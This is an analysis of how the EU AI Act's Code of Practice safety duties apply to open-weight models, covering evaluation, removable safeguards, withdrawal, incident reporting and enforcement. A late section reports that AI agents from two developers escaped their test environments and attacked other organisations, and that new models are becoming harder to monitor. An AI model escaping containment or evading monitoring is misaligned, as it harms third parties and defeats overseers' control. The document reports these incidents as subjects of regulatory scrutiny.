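The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of three in the Code of Practice, sets out the duties in practical detail. Georgetown University's research centre CSET calls it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers of the most advanced models to test and secure them. Signatories must examine four risks for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the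 model. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk and may release a model only if it meets them. Mistral has signed, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta aren't on the Commission's list of signatories.

The chapter has no separate rules for open-weight models and doesn't forbid publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues read the Code as steering open developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. The measures support that reading only implicitly, and developers mostly have to work out for themselves how each one applies to weights that anyone can download.

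### Evaluation

Publishing the weights interferes least with the duty to evaluate the model, because most of the work comes before release.

Releasing a model's weights changes the attacker that testers have to imagine. Signatories must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. An attacker using a hosted model has to work through the developer's interface, under its limits on tools and volume, while one with the weights can work unobserved for as long as they like. They can also remove the model's safeguards, which well-meaning users can weaken by accident while adapting the model. The test results that matter for an open release are therefore those for the model without its safeguards.

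Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already found safe or a proper search turns up nobody qualified. The European Commission's chapter gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search, and treats the same period as enough time for most evaluations. A provider that ran the search and then the evaluation would need eight weeks.

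Open weights make one duty easier to meet. After release, providers must give independent evaluators free access to the model, and publishing the weights is one permitted way to do so. Researchers who download a model don't have to apply for access or wait for the developer to agree to publication of their findings, which under the Code can take up to 30 business days. But evaluators are also entitled to the version with the fewest safeguards, so a developer that publishes only its safety-trained version must still give them the other.

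Evaluations also go out of date, because users may later connect the model to better tools or give it more computing power for each answer. Signatories have to allow for this with a safety margin. A developer that hosts its model can retest and adjust, but one that releases the weights has to choose a margin that will cover years of other people's improvements.

### Assessing and mitigating risk

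Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development, its placing on the market and its use. The European Commission's chapter defines use as use by the provider "or other actors", so a developer that publishes weights has to assess the risks from what others do with them.

Safeguards must be robust enough against deliberate attempts to defeat them, given how the developer releases the model. A safeguard that is adequate for a hosted model can therefore be inadequate for a downloadable one. The table shows how this applies to some of the chapter's examples.

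| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Available | Available, and it carries over at least partly into every copy |
| Training the model to refuse requests | Available, with other safeguards behind it | Lasts only while users leave it in place |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Covers all traffic | Covers only the developer's own service |
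| Widening access in stages | Available at any time | Available only until the weights are public |
| Giving others tools to reduce the risk | A useful extra | One of the few measures that can still help after release |

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to show that the model's abilities are acceptable in anyone's hands, either because they are limited or because defences elsewhere are good enough. A company that hosts a model with dangerous abilities can instead argue that the model is acceptable because the company's filters catch misuse.

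### Monitoring use

Signatories must keep monitoring a model after release to find out whether its risks have become unacceptable. Most of the methods the European Commission suggests don't require access to users' conversations, though logging inputs and outputs does. Without that access, providers can collect feedback, offer incident forms and rewards for finding flaws, or watch code repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use.

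An open-weight developer could therefore comply while knowing very little about how people misuse its model. If it also runs a chatbot on the model, it must monitor the chatbot too, but a careful attacker would use a private copy of the model.

It is also unclear when the monitoring of an open-weight model ends. The chapter defines the period as lasting until the model is retired from the market. For a hosted model, that is when the developer switches it off, but the definition doesn't specify whether deleting an open-weight model's download page is enough.

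### Withdrawal

If a model's risks become unacceptable, a signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. The Commission can also request this of any provider, signatory or not. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider.

A company that hosts its model could comply the same day. An open-weight developer could take down its page, ask repositories to remove copies and stop releasing new versions. It couldn't delete the copies on other people's machines, and it might not be able to withdraw permission to use them. The Apache 2.0 licence, which is common for open models, is expressly irrevocable.

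Restrictive licences don't solve the problem either. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

Withdrawal would still have some effect. Law-abiding firms would probably stop using the model, large repositories would probably remove it, and casual users would switch to something else. But these are mostly not the people the duty is meant to stop. The Act also lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores a request to withdraw a model, but it would be hard to justify a fine for failing to delete copies on other people's computers.

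### Changes made by others

Under the one-third rule, most people who modify someone else's model take on none of a provider's duties. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications need very little compute. Someone can remove a model's safeguards without taking on these duties, while the original developer must assess the risk of such changes without knowing who makes them.

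Gomes points out that closed models have a similar weakness if customers can fine-tune them. But that fine-tuning happens on the developer's machines, where the developer can screen the data, test the result and close the account. The European Commission says that control over the weights may matter in deciding who counts as the modifier. The developer of a closed model may therefore be responsible for its customers' fine-tuning as part of its own model, which would give it a reason to check what they do.

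Lowering the one-third threshold wouldn't help much, since someone who modifies a model to cause harm is unlikely to file documentation about it. Gomes suggests other laws for some cases, such as the EU's product liability rules for firms that deploy modified models, but concedes that liability does little about non-commercial misuse.

### Serious incidents

Signatories must report a serious incident to the AI Office within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved:

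| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In it they must analyze the cause, including the inputs people used and any safeguards that failed.

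If someone uses a downloaded model to write malware that shuts down a power grid, the record of their prompts is on their own computer. Police might find it months later, and the developer's two days to report the incident would start only when it learned what they had found. If the developer hosted the model, it could search its logs as soon as it suspected a link, and it might already have noticed the requests.

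Signatories must look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and social media, and tell users and downstream firms where to report them. But they only have to report "to the best of their knowledge", so an open-weight developer can comply with a report that leaves most of the cause unexplained. The AI Office will probably get fewer and less detailed reports about open-weight models, even if those models cause just as much harm. Counting these reports would therefore be a bad way to compare the safety of open and closed models.

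Cloud companies that host open models for their customers may have some of the missing information, but the chapter doesn't bind them. The Act's separate incident rules in Article 73 apply only to high-risk AI systems.

### Cybersecurity

The duty to protect a model from theft is the only one that ends when the weights become public. Under the European Commission's chapter, signatories must protect the model until they publish its weights or securely delete them.

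Until then, an open developer has to meet the same standard as a closed one. Its defences must be designed to stop at least insiders and an attack by about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It has to keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt them in storage and transit, and check the backgrounds of staff who can reach them. These protections matter even if the developer plans to publish the weights next month, because the final tests may show that it shouldn't, and by then a thief could already have leaked them.

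A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. The reasoning is that a thief could download the better model instead. Each strong open release therefore relaxes the security duty for weaker closed models, including those of other companies. It is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that is weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field, such as biology.

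Secrecy has no purpose once the weights are public, but users still need to know that their copy is genuine, because someone could distribute a tampered version. Developers can publish a digital fingerprint of the file so that people can easily check their copy. The chapter's list of security measures doesn't include publishing a fingerprint.

### What goes to the AI Office and what becomes public

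Signatories write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages risk across its models, and the Model Report applies that framework to one model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable, what the tests found, and how the safeguards work.

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
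| Framework | Full text, within five business days of the company confirming it | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | Full text by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Summary, on the same condition |
| Incident reports | Yes | No |
| Detailed documentation of architecture, tests and safeguards | On request | No |
| Criteria for choosing outside evaluators for post-release access | Yes | Yes |

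The company must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before release, so the AI Office should have it at least a week before. The company can submit the Model Report as late as the day of release, and the Office doesn't have to approve it. With the permitted delay, the full version can arrive three weeks after release.

A late report matters little for a hosted model, since the Office can still ask for changes. For an open-weight model, officials may read the full case for publishing the weights only after release, when nobody can reverse the decision. The interim report contains the justification for release, but not the detailed test results behind it. Removing the delay for open releases would be an easy improvement.

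The condition for publishing summaries should be easier to meet for open models, because people who run the model themselves have to supply some of the safeguards and can't do that well without knowing the risks the developer found. A company can leave out sensitive details, and it doesn't need to publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than one already found safe.

### The case for stricter work before release

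Özcan and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Safeguards that depend on the developer's control stop working at release, so the last good opportunity to prevent harm is before release. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, which is a strong argument for caution when the possible harm is very large, even if it is unlikely.

They add that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. Without tests and tracking beforehand, people may only discover that a model is dangerous after its release. They are concerned with advanced models and warn against treating all open models alike. Some of the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others.

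The weak point is the standard of proof, because developers can show that testers failed to get dangerous help from a model, but not that nobody ever will. If "demonstrated safety" means proof, no capable model will pass. If it means passing the available tests, the outcome depends on how good those tests are. Waiting also denies researchers and firms the use of the model.

### The case for judging the added risk

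The opposing view comes largely from a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that the question is how much risk an open model adds beyond the risk from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, judge how easily society can defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They concluded that the research available then was insufficient to measure the added risk.

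The framework is useful because it exposes the common mistake of treating a model's ability to explain something dangerous as strong evidence of risk when the same explanation is in a library book. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. If a new model is compared with open models already in circulation, each release raises the baseline for the next, and a series of small steps could lead to a model that nobody would have approved in a single step.

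The Code already uses some of this reasoning. The security exemption compares a model with the best open one. Signatories also have lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, as long as its benchmark scores are no higher and its risks are not materially greater. An open-weight model would have trouble qualifying against a hosted reference model, even with identical scores, because it lacks the hosted model's safeguards. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter go further in their accompanying statement, where they want the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

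Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models can reduce safety. If people can't get them lawfully, some will turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or developers outside Western rules, where nobody is checking. Countries without their own computing power would also become more dependent on a few suppliers. Gomes cites a study that found 49 cloud regions with AI chips in the United States and China together, and 52 in the rest of the world.

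The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned public AI tools. These cases show that people evade bans on chips and chatbots, but not how many would evade limits on open weights or whether those people would be the dangerous ones. Displacement also matters less for new models, since an unpublished model can't circulate unofficially unless someone steals or leaks it.

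Gomes would rather put safeguards in the hardware, with chips that can prove what they have run and limits on large, unverified computing jobs. That could eventually give governments some control over open models after release. But it would need new chips, wide international agreement and protection for users' privacy, so it doesn't help a provider meet Article 55 now.

### How far open models trail closed ones

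The added risk of an open release depends partly on how long closed models have had the same abilities. Özcan and colleagues report that Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. In October 2026, Epoch put the lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities alone.

These figures don't show whether the gap has narrowed, because the first covers a range of tasks and the second only one field. Both are also based on test scores, which may not reflect how much a model helps a real attacker. A single release can change the gap quickly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead of DeepSeek's R1 within months, and an update to R1 then narrowed the gap again. Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. Comparing open models only with publicly available closed models also understates their lag behind any stronger models that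 companies keep for internal use.

Even a reliable figure of six months wouldn't settle the dispute, because the risk an open release adds depends on how well closed developers' safeguards work. The open model would have abilities that closed models already had, but without outside control. Publishing its weights adds little risk if attackers can already get round the filters on an equally capable hosted model, but could add a lot if those filters hold.

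Six months also leaves little time to prepare. Under the Code, a company must normally update the Model Report for its most capable models every six months, so the AI Office might see only one update on a closed model before an open model caught up.

Developers can create a similar delay by hosting a model for a few months before publishing the weights. The European Commission's chapter lists this as a possible safeguard. Developers could then see whether and how people misuse the model before deciding whether to publish. Hosting first should be practical for companies that already run a chatbot or an API. A research group without a hosting service would need a partner to run the model, or could give outside evaluators the weights early under strict security.

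## How developers and the AI Office have acted so far

The training-content summary is the easiest duty in Chapter V for outsiders to check, because every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish one, whether the model is open or closed. It is much harder to tell whether the Act discourages open releases, because developers rarely explain why they keep their weights private.

### What the template asks for

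In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe it as a six-page form with three sections. The first identifies the provider, the model and the types of data, such as text or images. The second lists the sources in six groups: public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, users' data, synthetic data and anything else. The third covers how the provider processed the data. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, this includes how the provider respected rights holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

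The form is fairly coarse. Providers name the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, and smaller companies need to name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper with a large website can probably find itself on the list, but a novelist will learn only that the developer scraped a site that hosts books or used a named dataset of them.

The provider reports the size of its text data by ticking one of three boxes, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". A dense model with 70 billion parameters reaches the systemic-risk threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, so that box doesn't show whether such a model is above or below the threshold.

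The Commission won't audit the training data, according to WilmerHale, but it can act on complaints or on alerts from the scientific panel. If a provider leaves out an embarrassing dataset, the omission will probably go undetected unless an insider or a rights holder notices it.

### Who has published a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They then searched an index of open-source AI and found five documents, all for models whose weights people can download. This method was more likely to find summaries from open developers, so they may have missed one that a small closed developer had published on its own website. The Act only requires the summary to appear in the same context as the model, and there is no central register.

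They scored each document on up to 242 questions. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
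| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's grades are a little harsh. Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a summary, and it doesn't present the file as one. Blankvoort and colleagues included the file because its structure resembles the template. The file is certainly uninformative, though. For example, Microsoft answered one question about data sources by writing that it follows the laws on personal information.

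There are also reasons to be cautious about the high grades. The template asks relatively little about licensed data, the only kind Bria used to train its model, so Bria could score well while disclosing little. One person scored each document and a second checked the result with the first, so their judgments weren't independent. Outsiders usually can't check a summary against the actual data, except for models like Apertus, whose developers publish the data.

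The Act seems to have prompted little new disclosure from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, which already published far more about their data than the template requires. For them, the rule mainly put existing information into a standard form, which helps people compare models.

By January, the leading companies had published no summaries in the required form. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, that they were working on understanding the requirements. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission couldn't enforce it. A company could also argue that a recent release shares the August 2027 deadline of its older base model. Companies rarely say which base model a release came from, so outsiders can't tell how many of the missing summaries are breaches.

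Disclosure had barely improved by late August 2026. Many developers had provided few details or none, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because on 26 August Euractiv quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), she posted about enforcement on LinkedIn the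 following weekend, which may explain the later date.

The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models against theft, by humans or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been talking closely with some of them.

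The other set of requests was about copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv reports that the recipients had either not published the training-data summary or not answered informal questions about copyright, so the figure may include companies that had published a summary. Mondaq says the recipients had done neither, while Boursorama gives the figure for all the requests combined.

The Commission didn't name the companies that received its information requests. They are in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). It isn't known how many of them publish their models' weights, or whether any open-weight developer received the safety questions.

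Each request was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Companies have to answer, but Euractiv reports that the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not replying.

### Replies and later steps

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies to its requests from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission hasn't published the replies or said how many recipients have since produced a training-content summary. Receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

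The next steps concerned safety at two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer, their AI agents had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for details in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

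In December, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, which goes further than the Commission's statement.

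The companies could argue that the Act's research exemptions cover the incidents, because the agents were in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A court may have to decide, and neither argument depends much on whether a company publishes its weights.

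The Commission is also gaining ways to check what providers tell it. A regulation on how it evaluates models and runs proceedings that can end in fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups ask the EU to go further by verifying what providers declare, including how much compute they used, and being ready to impose fines and take models off the market.

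The AI Office has shown that it is willing to use its powers, but its visible pressure has focused on safety incidents. As of December 2026, there was no public sign of a fine or formal proceedings over a missing summary.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission says most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and Amazon, IBM and Writer have also signed. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI signed only the safety chapter and chose not to sign the transparency chapter.

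| Company | Signed | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole Code | Closed |
| Amazon, Writer | Whole Code | Flagship models closed |
| Google, OpenAI | Whole Code | Flagship models closed, some smaller models open |
| Microsoft | Whole Code | Phi models open |
| IBM | Whole Code | Granite models open |
| Mistral | Whole Code | Some open, some closed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Some older models open, newer ones closed |
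| Meta | Refused | Llama models open |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not on the list | Mostly open |

Most of the best-known open-weight developers have not signed the Code, but IBM and Mistral have, so the absences don't show that the Code is unworkable for open-weight developers. Meta refused in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. Signing is also less useful to developers with the open-source exemption, because they don't owe the documentation that the transparency chapter helps providers write.

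In their 2025 index, Wan and colleagues found that signatories score slightly higher for transparency. Much of that lead comes from the two top scorers, IBM and Writer. The other five signatories in the index average 36, compared with 31 for the six companies that signed one chapter or nothing.

This doesn't show that signing makes companies disclose more. The index covered models released by May 2025, before the Code appeared that July. A company that already documents its models well also has less to lose by signing. Mistral signed the whole Code and still scored lower than Meta, which refused to sign. The transparency chapter is mainly about documentation for the AI Office and downstream firms, so even a company that followed it fully might score no better on an index of public information.

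### Whether the rules deter open release

Licences that exclude Europeans are the most visible evidence for deterrence. Meta's terms for the Llama 3.2 vision models (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) grant no rights to people who live in the EU or companies with their main office there, although Europeans may use products that others build on these models. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

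The AI Act probably wasn't Meta's main reason for withholding multimodal models from the EU. Both releases came before any duty in Chapter V applied. When Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold the models, it said EU regulation was unpredictable, and it was then in a dispute over whether data-protection law let it train on Europeans' posts. That same month it released Llama 3.1 405B, a text model well over the systemic-risk threshold, without excluding the EU. If Meta had been worried mainly about the Act, it would have had more reason to withhold that model than the smaller vision models.

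Tencent's motive is less clear. The Act can't explain why Tencent excludes the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent law, but the Act may be one of several foreign laws that the company's lawyers wanted to avoid.

These exclusions burden European developers whatever the motive, because a firm that builds such a model into a product for the EU market takes on the provider's duties without the open-source exemption.

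There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a developer citing the Act as its reason for delaying or cancelling an open release. Companies hold models back for other reasons. Wright records that OpenAI paused a model in August 2026 over cybersecurity concerns, but its flagship models are closed. Meta's warning that the Code would hold back AI in Europe is a prediction from an interested party.

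Developers have continued to release open-weight models since the duties began on 2 August 2025. OpenAI published two under the Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August. It reported that training the larger one took 2.1 million H100-hours, which is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed and utilisation in the Commission's example. Mistral published Mistral Large 3 under the same licence that December. DeepSeek and Z.ai have also kept publishing weights.

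OpenAI's larger model is well under the systemic-risk threshold on that estimate, so its release shows little about whether the heavier duties deter developers. A release also shows little if the developer was ignoring the rules, which it could do without risking a fine until August 2026. The companies that answered the Commission's requests now have a better idea of what compliance will involve, so their next releases will be more informative.

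DeepSeek's low training compute isn't evidence that the Act's duties deterred it from using more. The company released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, months before the duties applied, and American limits on chip exports gave it enough reason to use less compute.

Evidence on cost is just as limited, since the estimates that Yew and colleagues cite aren't specific to the duties of an exempt open-source developer. The most direct evidence comes from Blankvoort and colleagues, who say that small teams have produced good summaries "without being overburdened". But they infer this from the finished documents, and no team has published the hours it spent. The Apertus team told them that Blankvoort and colleagues' scoring framework could help small and open providers fill in the form, which suggests that the form isn't self-explanatory.

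If the training-data summary took one person a month and cost €10,000, that would be roughly a tenth of the computing cost for the smallest model covered by the Act, and about a thousandth for a model at the systemic-risk threshold. A team that trained on donated computing might still find it a burden. For a large company that has scraped much of the web, the paperwork is trivial and the main drawback is the added risk of lawsuits. Closed developers face the same risk, so it gives companies a reason to resist the summary but little reason to keep their weights private.

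The Article 55 duties are more likely to affect whether developers release a model's weights. Outside evaluations, protection against theft and incident reporting all cost much more than filling in a six-page form, and mitigating risk is harder once the weights are public. Nobody seems to have published what these duties cost an open-weight developer. Without the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, outsiders can't check whether developers still publish the weights of such models.
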